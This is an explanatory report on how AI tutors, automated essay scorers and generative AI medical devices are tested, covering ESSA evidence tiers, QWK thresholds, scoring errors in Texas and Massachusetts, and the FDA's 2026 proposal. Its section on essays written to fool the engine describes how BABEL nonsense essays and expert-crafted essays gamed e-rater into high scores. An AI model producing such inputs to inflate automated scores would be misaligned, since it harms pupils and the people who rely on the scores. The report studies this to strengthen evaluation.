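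The duties on thinking and emotional dependence are harder to test, because a transcript can't show how the tutor affected the pupil. GPT Tutor would probably pass a test of whether it gives hints before answers, but it took the exam without the chatbot to find that its pupils had learned no more than the textbook group.

Human supervision during a trial can also hide what an unsupervised product would do. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the mathematics platform Eedi, reports a trial with 165 pupils in five UK schools. Human tutors checked every message the AI drafted and revised it if necessary. Pupils in these sessions solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for pupils whom human tutors taught without AI. The result supports using AI when a tutor checks each message. For an AI tutor that replies to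 pupils directly, the useful safety figures from such a trial would be how often the drafts needed correction and how serious the errors were.

A single school can't run most of these tests because it doesn't have the attackers or clinicians they require, though it can check that an alert reaches its safeguarding lead on a Friday afternoon. If every school has to judge the supplier's evidence itself, many will accept the supplier's word. A shared testing body could run the same conversations on every product and publish the failure rates.

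### How US rules grade evidence

US federal education law has a system for grading evidence that a program helps pupils. The Every Student Succeeds Act (ESSA) of 2015 defines four tiers:

- *strong* evidence comes from at least one well-designed and well-run experiment, usually randomized, with a statistically significant benefit;
- *moderate* evidence comes from a quasi-experiment, which compares similar groups without assigning them at random;
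- *promising* evidence comes from a correlational study that adjusts for differences between users and non-users;
- a program in the lowest tier *demonstrates a rationale*, meaning that research suggests it should work and someone is studying whether it does.

In its guidance for the top two tiers, the US Department of Education also looks for at least 350 students, or 50 groups of ten or more, at more than one site. For strong evidence, a study's students and setting should both resemble those of the school that plans to use the program. The Sierra Leone trial is large enough, but it would only weakly support a claim about schools in Ohio.

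*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that Arizona pupils who solved at least two problems a week with Goblins, an AI mathematics tutor, scored 0.11 SD higher than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. More motivated pupils may have chosen to practise more, so this result could count as promising evidence at best, which is one of the lower tiers.

The What Works Clearinghouse, run by the department's research institute, reviews the quality of individual studies. A randomized trial can get the highest rating if few participants drop out and dropout rates are similar in both groups. A quasi-experiment, or a trial with high dropout, can get at most the second-highest rating, and only if the groups were similar at the start. A starting difference of up to 0.05 SD is acceptable, one between 0.05 and 0.25 SD requires statistical adjustment, and a larger one disqualifies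 the comparison.

The Tennessee trial shows why the rules on missing pupils matter. Pupils left the remedial sessions when their scores improved, so a study of only those who remained would omit many of the program's successes. Oreopoulos and Low included every pupil, and the two groups' starting scores differed by 0.04 SD. When they excluded pupils who had moved on, the difference rose to 0.09 SD.

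That trial found a significant gain per term, so it could plausibly support a claim of strong evidence. The claim would cover Khan Academy and Khanmigo together, but a seller could easily present it as proof that the AI tutor works. A standard for AI tutors should therefore require a comparison against the same product with the AI switched off. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues varied access to the AI in a smaller experiment in the same district. They conclude that AI can add value to practice software if the program requires pupils to work through their mistakes, but the gains on a later test were only marginally significant.

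Neither system licenses products. Some federal money for improving struggling schools can be spent only on programs in the top three tiers, but a school can use other funds to buy a tutor with no evidence that it works. The tiers grade benefit, not safety, so a tutor with strong evidence could still fail to report a pupil's disclosure of abuse. The rules also don't require a new study when the model behind a product changes.

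### Are trials too slow?

Developers can object that the product tested in a trial no longer exists by the time the results are published. The Maryland trial ran in autumn 2025, and its results appeared in October 2026, when GPT-4o was more than two years old. Even the trial in Sierra Leone, which lasted only nine weeks, took another five months to publish, and Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro six weeks after the trial began.

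Google and Fab AI had decided in advance to let the app update as it would in any classroom. They argue that short, realistic trials can guide schools sooner and complement longer research, and they are running a series of them in several countries. But one test at the end can't separate the effects of the two models. Nine weeks is also too short to show whether pupils keep using the tutor once the novelty wears off.

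*StudentBench* (2026) tests versions more directly. It compares AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring for the GRE, a US admissions test for graduate study. The researchers randomly assign a model to each student in the AI group and add new models as they become available. They count two kinds of tutoring as equivalent if their effects differ by less than 0.25 SD. That margin is too wide for a school, since it is about as large as the whole gain in Sierra Leone and three to four times the yearly gain in Tennessee. A study that randomly assigned individual students would need about 3,100 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between two versions. A large platform has that many users, but most schools do not.

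A new model may also matter less for learning than the objection assumes. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between the effects of older and newer model versions. This is weak evidence that the versions are equivalent, and it is not evidence about safety. But in Tennessee the main obstacle was that pupils seldom asked for help, and a more capable model would not help those who never asked.

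Monitoring can quickly show whether an update changes how pupils use a tutor. In January 2026 Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically beside each exercise. Researchers found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it in the message records, so they knew without waiting for test scores that the update had not solved the problem. In Maryland, 73.8% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work. A university could have noticed that pattern within weeks and changed the settings.

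Logs can't measure what pupils know without the chatbot. To find out, a platform could keep a random tenth of classes on the old version for a term and give every class the same short quiz with the chatbot switched off.

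## Automated essay scoring: numerical acceptance thresholds in education

Testing researchers developed numerical acceptance thresholds for automated essay scoring more than a decade ago, and some US states now apply them when scoring millions of pupils' answers. Neither the UK's product safety standards nor the EU's AI Act, which classifies automated grading as high-risk, specifies how accurate educational software must be.

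An automated essay score can change what a school teaches a pupil next. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, studied a test that helps determine which pupils need English language services. If a scoring engine marks a pupil's writing too low, the pupil may spend a year in lessons meant for weaker writers. Different people usually score a pupil's essays from year to year, so their individual errors tend to cancel out, but an engine that scores a pupil wrongly because of their style can repeat the error on every test.

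### The pass marks

To build an engine, developers collect essays that people have scored, train the program on most of them and compare its scores with the human scores on the rest. Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, proposed limits for this comparison that are still in wide use:

- agreement between the engine and human raters, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) or correlation, of at least 0.70;
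- a QWK less than 0.10 below the QWK between two human raters;
- an average score within 0.15 SD of the human average.

The first limit, a correlation of 0.70, is not especially strict, because it means the engine's scores account for about half of the variation in human scores (0.70² = 0.49). Williamson and colleagues also ask for evidence beyond agreement, including how scores relate to independent measures and affect subgroups.

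QWK penalizes a disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. It can be written as

QWK = 1 − *D*/*E*,

where *D* is the average squared difference between the human and machine scores for the same essay, and *E* is what that average would be if someone shuffled the machine scores among the essays at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

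A good overall result can hide a bad result for one group, as in this invented example. Human raters score 200 essays from 1 to 4, with equal numbers at each score. Twenty of the essays, five at each score, are by writers still learning English. On the other 180, the engine's score differs from the raters' by one point on 36 essays, half too high and half too low. On the learners' essays, the engine turns every 2 into a 1, every 3 into a 2 and every 4 into a 2. The learners' average squared difference is (5 × 1 + 5 × 1 + 5 × 4)/20 = 1.5. The average expected by chance, *E*, is 2.5, so their quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is 1 − 1.5/2.5 = 0.40.

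| | Essays | Same score | QWK | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pupils | 200 | 74.5% | 0.87 | −0.09 SD |
| Other pupils | 180 | 80% | 0.92 | 0 |
| English learners | 20 | 25% | 0.40 | −1.15 SD |

The engine passes comfortably overall, but the learners lose a full point on average. This is the hidden stratification that the hip fracture audit tested for. Checking QWK in each group would not always reveal it. If the engine had taken only one point off each of the 15 learners' essays that scored above 1, their QWK would be exactly 0.70, which passes, but their average would still be 0.76 SD too low. A standard therefore also needs a limit on the average difference for each group.

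*Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018) reports that human scores for certain demographic groups taking the GRE differ notably from those of e-rater, an engine from the testing organization ETS.

### The limits in use in Texas

Texas applied these limits to live scores in spring 2024. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 9.69 million written answers in reading and language arts. The engine alone scored about 72% of them. Human scorers handled the rest, which included a random sample, unusual answers and answers on which the engine had low confidence. On the random sample, every question met the state's criteria.

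Williamson and colleagues wrote their limits for engines that complement human scoring. An engine can make more mistakes acceptably when a human also scores each essay, so these limits are weak grounds for using an engine as the only scorer.

The limit on how far an engine's agreement can fall below human agreement is also easier to meet when human raters disagree. On one grade 4 short-answer question, two human raters had a QWK of 0.68. The engine's QWK was 0.74, but 0.59 would have been enough because Texas applied the 0.70 minimum only to essays. An engine with a high QWK can still make large errors on individual responses. On the grade 10 essay, the engine's QWK for ideas was 0.87, yet 12% of its scores differed from the human score by two or more points on a six-point scale.

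The agency's accuracy figures leave out essays that the engine automatically scores as zero, such as those that are blank, have fewer than nine words or mostly copy the passage. These made up about 10% of all essays and 16% of those in grade 3. The engine does not send them to a human scorer. Most probably deserve a zero, but an error in this step could go unnoticed.

To address one kind of distribution shift, Texas trains the engine on earlier answers to each question, then retrains it on that year's answers and rescores everything. Such engines are known to be weak on new questions. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that New Hampshire had returned to human scoring because its engine, from the same company as Texas's, had not been trained on a new set of writing prompts.

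### Essays written to fool the engine

For an ETS study of e-rater, *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001), writing experts who knew how the engine worked tried to write essays that would score higher or lower than they deserved. They were better at getting scores that were too high than too low. The study warned about using such an engine as the only scorer in a high-stakes test. According to a 2014 summary of the study, later versions of e-rater flag essays of this kind.

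Les Perelman, a writing researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later developed the BABEL generator, a program that writes essays with no coherent meaning. He reports in *BABEL Generator* that these essays consistently got high scores from several scoring engines, including e-rater. The engines base scores partly on measurable proxies for quality, such as spelling, text complexity and sentence variation, and a text can do well on all of these without making sense.

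ETS responded by developing a detector for BABEL essays. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) studied whether software could recognize these essays without flagging genuine ones, and a 2023 patent, *Developing An E-rater Advisory To Detect Babel-generated Essays*, describes a classifier trained on both kinds of essay. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman objects that this "solves a problem that does not exist", because BABEL was a research tool meant to show that students could take any essay, however incoherent, and add features that raise its automated score.

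The objection is valid, because a detector trained on one generator's essays may miss nonsense from another source. A standard should require tests with nonsense that the developer did not train on. It should also limit false alarms on genuine essays, especially those by pupils still learning the language, and require that a person review flagged essays instead of the system giving them a zero.

An engine that wrongly gives a nonsense essay a high score can do more harm when it scores alone than when a human also scores the essay. *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014) describes a model in which e-rater is used only to check a human score, so such an error would produce an obvious disagreement between the two scores.

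### Scoring errors in Massachusetts and Texas

In 2025 the scoring engine for the Massachusetts state tests (MCAS) gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays. According to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), the state blamed a temporary technical issue. A teacher in Lowell discovered the problem, and one essay's score rose from 0 to 6 out of 7 on review. The state said the problem affected one or two pupils in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays would average nearly ten per district.

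The usual acceptance thresholds would not have detected this failure, because even if every affected essay had lost six points, the average across all essays would have fallen by only about 0.01 points. Human rescoring had a better chance of detecting it. Massachusetts DESE, the state's education department, says that people rescore 10% of essays in grades 3 to 8. At that rate, a random sample would have included about 140 of the wrong scores, but they would have been scattered among some 75,000 pairs of scores, many of which differ for ordinary reasons. Requiring someone to investigate every pair with a very large gap would be more useful here than adding another limit on averages.

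Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reports that Texas schools' requests for human rescoring of reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. Reviewers raised more than 13,300 scores in 2026, about one for every five requests. The engine had given 58% of the raised scores, and people had given the rest.

These figures don't show that the engine is worse than human scorers. People first score only about a quarter of the answers but account for a larger share of the corrections, though they also get the harder answers. Schools choose which scores to challenge and have little reason to challenge one that is too high, so the one-in-five rate doesn't apply to all pupils. The rate does show that many errors remained despite good average agreement. Correcting them depended on each school knowing that it could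 ask. Scoring everything by hand would avoid the engine's errors, but the state estimates it would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year.

### Language models as scorers

Newer engines use language models. In *NZCER review of NZQA's internal Automated Text Scoring (ATS) Model Performance*, Dong, Darr and Lawes (2026) evaluated such an engine, which New Zealand's qualifications authority had built for its literacy exam. They compared its separate scores for accuracy, content, language and structure with those of human markers on 37,469 essays, most close to the pass mark.

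The average QWK was 0.717, which passes the usual threshold and exceeds the figure of about 0.6 that the reviewers consider typical of two human markers. The average machine score was 0.12 SD below the average human score, which also passes. But of the 16 combinations of task and criterion, seven had a QWK below 0.70 and four had an average difference of more than 0.15 SD. The largest difference, for content on one task, was 0.45 SD when the reviewers calculated it from unrounded machine scores. It would be about 0.25 SD with whole-number scores, so a standard has to specify which to use.

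QWK was 0.739 for boys and 0.674 for girls. The engine would fail a strict subgroup rule for girls, but it matched the human marker's score 79.3% of the time for girls and 80.0% for boys. QWK tends to be lower when a group's scores are closer together, even if the engine's errors are the same size, so the gap in QWK is weak evidence of unfairness. The figures by ethnicity are harder to interpret because the engine matched the human score about 74% of the time both for Māori pupils and for all others, but 80% of the time across the whole sample.

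The engine is more clearly weak at the top of the scale. Human markers gave the highest mark 7,258 times across the four criteria, and the engine agreed only 15% of the time, usually giving one mark less. The engine and the human markers scored the same essays, so this gap can't be explained by a sample of borderline essays, which is the reason the reviewers give for the shortage of top marks. Some of the human marks may have been generous. Still, a standard should require agreement at each score level, because 80% overall agreement can hide this problem.

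Dong and colleagues also examined the six essays with the largest disagreements. In each case, software had cut off part of the text before it reached the engine. The reviewers consider the engine ready for wider use if people continue to check borderline and low-confidence essays.

A language model that scores one task well may not do as well on another that seems easier. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 results from studies of language models that score children's short answers. The difficulty of a task for human experts had no detectable effect on how well the models scored it, and some of the easiest tasks for people were the hardest for the models. Developers therefore can't use high agreement between human raters as evidence that a model will score a task well.

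### What agreement with human raters leaves out

Human scores contain random errors, and QWK does not separate these from the engine's errors. Casabianca and colleagues study a measure that tries to do so, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error. It estimates the average score that many raters would give each essay, then calculates how much closer the engine comes to that score than if every essay were given the same average mark. On one question they report, the engine easily passed on QWK (0.86) and average difference (0.01 SD) but reduced the error by only 25%. The measure requires two human scores for at least a sample of essays.

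Averaging raters' scores can't remove an error that most of them share. If they all undervalue a dialect, an engine that copies them will undervalue it too and still show excellent agreement with them. ETS acknowledges that researchers know little about how raters reach their judgements. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) therefore treat the relationship between machine scores and other measures of writing ability as critical evidence. For example, a school system could ask experts who haven't seen the test results to judge essays that pupils wrote over a whole term, then compare those judgements with the machine scores.

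Even a perfectly accurate score can lead to a placement that does not help the pupil. A school system could test whether extra support helps by comparing pupils who scored just above and just below the cut-off for it, since they write about equally well but are taught differently. It could also test whether machine scoring itself affects learning by randomly assigning borderline essays to the engine or to two expert readers, then comparing how well the two groups of pupils write a year later.

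## The FDA's 2026 proposal for testing generative AI medical devices

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on how it might test medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new text or other content. The pass marks for essay-scoring engines don't carry over to medical chatbots, because developers can compare an essay score with a human's, while a chatbot can answer the same patient in countless acceptable ways and many dangerous ones. The paper has no legal force. The FDA states that it is neither draft nor final guidance, sets no expectations for evidence, and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

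The proposal covers only products that meet the legal definition of a medical device. Software that changes a patient's medication probably does, but software that drafts appointment letters may not.

### What already applies

The FDA has authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled devices since 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Sources disagree about whether any of them uses generative AI. The Congressional Research Service found none, and MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses it "in a regulated way". But Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cites an UpDoc product cleared in December 2025. In that product, a language model talks to the patient, a fixed protocol sets the treatment rules, and clinicians supervise. The sources may disagree about whether such a product counts as a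 generative AI device. Its design is easier to test than a model that gives free-form advice, because the language model can misunderstand a patient but can't make up a treatment rule.

Manufacturers can already get permission for some future updates by including a predetermined change control plan in the original application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorizes it, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. For example, the maker of a fracture detector could plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided it still finds 95% of fractures. The first plans date from 2020, several years before Congress authorized them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

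These plans suit changes that the manufacturer controls and can describe. But many generative devices run on a foundation model, a general-purpose model usually supplied by another company. If that company replaces the model, the device maker may not know what changed. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) identifies this as a tension in the proposal, since nobody can fully specify such updates years ahead.

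In January 2025 the FDA also issued draft guidance for AI-enabled devices in general. According to the American Medical Association's *The states are stepping up on health AI regulation*, it recommends how manufacturers should describe a product's intended use, validate its performance and communicate the results. The AMA, which represents physicians, urged the FDA to finalize the draft. Another commenter, quoted in RAPS's *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance*, objected that the draft "encourages, but does not require" monitoring after release. Manufacturers preparing an application should check whether the FDA has replaced the draft.

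### Two axes of risk

Under the 2026 proposal, the FDA would ask what each function of a device does and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on the first axis, *activity*:

- non-directive information, such as a score for the risk of future heart disease;
- action-directing information, such as strong advice to seek emergency care;
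- action under a clinician's supervision;
- fully autonomous action.

The second axis, *consequences*, runs from limited to severe. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat ranks lower than autonomously ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke. Giving information can also rank high. In the FDA's examples, as Innolitics reports them, advice about hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice about chest pain or an insulin dose ranks high.

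The FDA would judge an output by its substance. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make an instruction less directive, and a conversation that begins with general information can gradually become directive. The agency is also considering a higher position for outputs that users can't check for themselves.

A chatbot that advises people on whether to seek care can miss emergencies or send people to hospital unnecessarily. Suppose 10,000 people consult a chatbot, 1% of them have an emergency, and it recognizes 95% of the emergencies but also sends 10% of everyone else to hospital. It misses five emergencies and sends 990 people unnecessarily, about ten for every patient who needed to go. A test that counted only missed emergencies would favour a chatbot that sends everyone to hospital.

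### Placing a medication-adjusting agent

A hypothetical AI agent serves adults with type 2 diabetes who inject long-acting insulin once a day. Each week it asks about their morning glucose readings and decides whether the dose should change. An insulin overdose is dangerous, so most versions of the agent rank high on consequences, but they differ on the activity axis.

The FDA hasn't said what evidence each position would require. The last column lists evidence it might reasonably ask for, with each row adding to the one above.

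| What the agent does | Activity | Evidence that might follow |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the patient a summary of the readings | Non-directive information | Benchmarks for calculation and clarity, and tests on stored readings |
| Tells the patient to change the dose | Action-directing information | A study with ordinary patients that counts missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals |
| Prepares a dose change for a clinician to approve | Supervised action | A test of how many deliberately wrong doses clinicians stop |
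| Changes the dose itself | Fully autonomous action | A supervised prospective study, hard limits on doses and a gradual release |

The ranking of the middle two rows is debatable. A patient can act on a wrong instruction immediately, whereas a clinician has a chance to stop a wrong order. Advice to a patient could therefore be more dangerous than a supervised action, even though it ranks lower on the activity axis. The FDA allows adjustments for who receives the output, but a single scale still combines how much the software does with how well someone checks it.

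Supervising clinicians also have to catch the agent's errors. If the agent proposes a dangerous dose in 1% of cases and clinicians stop 90% of those, patients receive a dangerous dose in 0.1% of cases. If clinicians stop only 10%, as in the study of general practitioners that Nagendran and colleagues mention, patients receive one in 0.9% of cases.

### Ten things to benchmark

Because nobody can test every possible conversation, the FDA is considering an approach loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. A device would first go through what the FDA calls *benchmarking*, the equivalent of an exam, and then *clinical confirmation*, the equivalent of supervised practice. Both would test the finished product, including its instructions, safeguards and user interface, so a high score for the foundation model alone would not be enough.

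Innolitics lists ten elements of benchmarking in four groups. Manufacturers would choose those relevant to their product. The examples below apply the elements to the insulin agent.

| Group | Element | Example for the insulin agent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing emergencies | The patient mentions sweating, then confusion, several messages apart |
| Safety | Staying within its role | The patient pressures it to approve a much larger dose |
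| Safety | Handling uncertainty | The readings contradict each other, so it should refer the patient to a clinician |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | The patient has just started a steroid, which raises glucose |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | It should ask about missed injections before raising the dose |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | The patient gives a reading in the wrong unit |
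| Clinical proficiency | Communication | The patient can repeat the new dose correctly |
| Generalizability | Consistency | It gives the same advice when the patient rewords the question |
| Generalizability | Performance across groups | It understands different accents and levels of literacy |
| Agentic conduct | Safe use of tools | It notices that an order to the pharmacy failed |

Excessive refusal also counts as a failure, so an agent can't pass by declining every difficult case. The generalizability tests come closest to out-of-distribution testing, but a list of variations doesn't define the full range of conditions the agent is meant to handle. The manufacturer would still have to state which patients, medicines and languages it claims to cover.

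Generative systems can also answer the same question differently each time. If a case produces a dangerous answer one time in 20, a single run misses it 95% of the time, and ten runs miss it about 60% of the time. A standard therefore needs to specify how many times to run each case and whether one dangerous answer is enough to fail the case.

The FDA recognizes that public benchmarks can lose their value, for example when test questions end up in a model's training data. One option is for independent organizations to keep secret test sets, according to the law firm WSGR. The FDA would expect graders, whether people or language models, to be independent of both the device manufacturer and the model developer. Independence alone would not stop a language-model judge from preferring fluent answers to correct ones, a problem Atkinson found. Innolitics suggests checking such a judge against a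 sample that people have graded.

### Why good benchmark scores are not enough

An Oxford study shows that a chatbot's score when tested alone can differ greatly from the score of people using it. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what the condition might be and what kind of care to seek. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models from 2024 or any source they would normally use.

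When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases but chose the right level of care in only 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the comparison group on either measure.

Patients can leave out symptoms the model needs, and they can overlook the right suggestion in a list of several. The participants were acting out written cases rather than describing their own symptoms, and newer models may ask better questions, so the actual rates could be quite different today. But testing with human participants remains a sound method, and it captures these omissions and oversights, which no benchmark of the model alone can measure. Bean and colleagues also found that conversations with simulated patients did not predict the failures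 of real users.

The FDA gives five options for clinical confirmation. For the insulin agent, they would provide different kinds of evidence.

*Retrospective evaluation* runs the device on past patients' information, and *shadow deployment* is another name for a silent trial. Both can reveal dangerous recommendations, but as with the AI Clinician, neither can show how patients would have responded to them. In *standardized patient interactions*, trained actors play patients and answer the agent's questions. The conversation can therefore change with the agent's decisions, but the actor's glucose level can't respond to the treatment it recommends. Actors who know their case well may also give clearer answers than ordinary patients would.

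In *clinician adjudication*, doctors judge the device's answers on real cases. This works for a single reply, but doctors have a harder time judging whether six reasonable-looking dose increases in a row were too many. Only the last option, a *prospective study*, shows what happens to patients when the agent's advice affects their treatment.

Innolitics presents the five as steps of increasing rigour and patient exposure. For a sequential agent, they are better seen as complementary, because a manufacturer could pass the first four without learning whether the agent's doses work over several weeks. A simulator with a validated model of insulin could provide some of that evidence before any patient takes part.

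### What the FDA leaves open

The proposal's largest gap concerns the pass mark. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, argues that manufacturers must derive it from the requirements they set when designing a product, and that the FDA doesn't discuss how to write those requirements for a device whose answers vary. Lenz considers this omission more fundamental than the choice of tests. Unlike "Give safe advice about insulin," the requirement "Never recommend an increase after a reading below 70 mg/dL" is testable, but someone would have to write hundreds of such rules, and they still wouldn't cover every conversation.

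A pass mark also needs a comparator. The FDA suggests either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or the performance of "a median clinician in practice", as Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports. A device can pass by one standard and fail by the other. If the median clinician agrees with the panel in 80% of cases and the device agrees in 85%, the device is better than the median clinician but would fail a requirement to match the panel 90% of the time. The device's errors may also be more harmful than the clinician's, even though it disagrees with the panel less often.

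In some cases the FDA might compare the device with the care patients would otherwise get, including delayed care or none. This comparison could justify an imperfect device where specialists are scarce. But the device would then be acceptable in some regions but not others, so its approval would have to specify where it applies.

The FDA also asks how to set sample sizes when a study doesn't measure a traditional health outcome. This is especially important for severe errors. If an agent makes no dangerous recommendations in 300 independent cases, the true rate could still be about 1%. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, a manufacturer would need about 3,000 cases with no dangerous recommendations. A study large enough to show good average agreement with clinicians could be much too small to rule out that rate.

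Covington identifies two further gaps. The FDA doesn't say how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the existing device classes, which already determine much of what manufacturers must submit. The agency also proposes no separate framework for agents. It asks how autonomy, tools and chains of actions should affect the pass marks, but doesn't say whether an agent passes if each step looks acceptable but the steps together cause harm. For the insulin agent, a pass mark would need at least a limit on each dose change and another on the total change over several weeks.

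### Less evidence before release, more monitoring after it

The FDA is considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more monitoring once a device is in use. Manufacturers might repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after every update, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and look for changes in patients, data or performance.

Innolitics argues strongly for this trade. A premarket study tests one version on one group of patients, months before release, and its cost can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. Monitoring can find problems that no one predicted, and it continues as the product changes. Innolitics sells regulatory services to device companies, so it has an interest in easier approval, but its argument about changing products is sound. The Epic Sepsis Model and Tandem's phone app both caused problems that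 earlier tests had not revealed.

Monitoring finds a failure only after patients have encountered it. If clinicians review a random 2% of conversations, they will see, on average, one in every 50 dangerous replies, and they still have to recognize it. Reviewers could find more by concentrating on risky conversations, provided those are identified correctly. Monitoring can also miss harms that appear late or that clinicians blame on the patient's illness.

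The trade therefore makes most sense when harm is mild, reversible and quickly visible. It is much harder to justify for an agent that starts stroke treatment. Limiting the number of patients would help in either case, because the manufacturer could raise the limit only after the monitoring had covered enough patients.

FDA guidance already allows data collected after release to answer some remaining questions about a device's effectiveness. In Lenz's experience, the agency has been reluctant to allow this in practice, and it might need new powers to enforce some of the monitoring. The FDA is trying something similar in a pilot called TEMPO, which lets some digital health companies offer products without premarket authorization while they collect data from patients. According to Innolitics, one participant is Limbic, which makes an AI therapy agent.

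The original benchmark results would serve as a baseline for later versions. Comparing total scores is not enough, because a new version can be more dangerous than the old one and still get the same score. For example, both versions might fail 20 of 1,000 cases, but the old one gave slightly confusing explanations and the new one misses emergencies. The manufacturer should compare the versions case by case and treat any new severe error as a failure until someone has investigated it.

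Device makers also need to know when the underlying model changes. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information about a model's training data, known failures and updates, which device makers could cite in their applications. The device maker would still have to prove that its product is safe. The FDA concedes that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information. A device maker could get more reliable protection from a contract that keeps the model version fixed and requires notice of any change, supported by frequent tests for unannounced changes.

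### Responses from physicians, industry and patients

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. They argue that the companies that make the tools are best equipped to evaluate them. Developers are better placed to evaluate the model, its updates and the benchmarks, which a hospital can't easily inspect. But only a hospital can check that an alert reaches someone at night or that staff have time to review a dose. The Epic Sepsis Model performed differently from one hospital to the next, so a developer's tests can't replace local ones.

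Physicians also want to keep control of treatment. In June 2026 the AMA adopted policies calling for transparency, audits and physician oversight wherever AI affects care, according to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026). A device at the fully autonomous end of the FDA's axis would be unacceptable under such a policy however well it performed, whereas in the FDA's grid autonomy is a risk that evidence can offset.

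The most detailed business response is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber supports the two axes but says manufacturers and reviewers have no consistent way to place a device on them. It asks for objective criteria with worked examples from different areas of medicine. It also warns that sharp boundaries would lead companies to design products around the categories instead of the risks. Both concerns are reasonable. For example, a company could avoid the word "increase" but show a graph that makes the larger dose the obvious choice. One remedy is to test what users do after reading the output, whatever its wording.

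The Chamber also objects to treating a product as riskier just because patients use it. It wants the FDA to consider the whole path from output to treatment, including any clinician who reviews the output. By this standard, a summary for the next appointment is much safer than advice to change a dose today. But the Oxford study supports some extra caution about patient-facing products, because people can get poor results from a model that performs well on its own. The FDA could presume that these products are riskier and let manufacturers rebut that with a study of real users.

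Finally, the Chamber prefers tests of specific tasks to claims of general "competency". This would make results easier to interpret, since a device that passes an exam on diabetes may still answer questions about pregnancy badly. But patients can raise any subject, so a manufacturer also has to show that the device recognizes questions outside its tasks.

*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026, MedTech Dive) reports that in an earlier FDA consultation on monitoring AI devices, patients called for stronger reporting after release, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, and device companies asked the agency to rely on its existing rules. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that after a 2024 FDA meeting on generative AI, the industry group AdvaMed said the agency's existing powers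 were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology said the FDA's approval routes needed updating.

### Utah's prescription renewals

While the FDA was still asking questions, Utah began letting AI renew existing prescriptions for common long-term medicines. The state announced the pilot, with the company Doctronic, in January 2026. Under the announced plan, physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software could issue renewals in that class on its own. This is staged autonomy, in which a system gets more independence as evidence accumulates.

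On the FDA's grid, the pilot would move from supervised to fully autonomous action. Renewing a medicine usually carries less risk than choosing a new dose, because a clinician has already prescribed it. The main danger is a change in the patient since then, such as kidney disease, pregnancy or a new medicine that interacts with the old one.

A review of 250 renewals would probably reveal a common problem. But if physicians found no serious errors, the true rate could still be about 1.2%. A review of this size is also of little use without a rule for what happens when a reviewer finds an error. The state could require the count to restart after a serious error or any major change to the software. Reviewers should make their own decision before seeing the software's, since they may otherwise approve renewals they would have refused.

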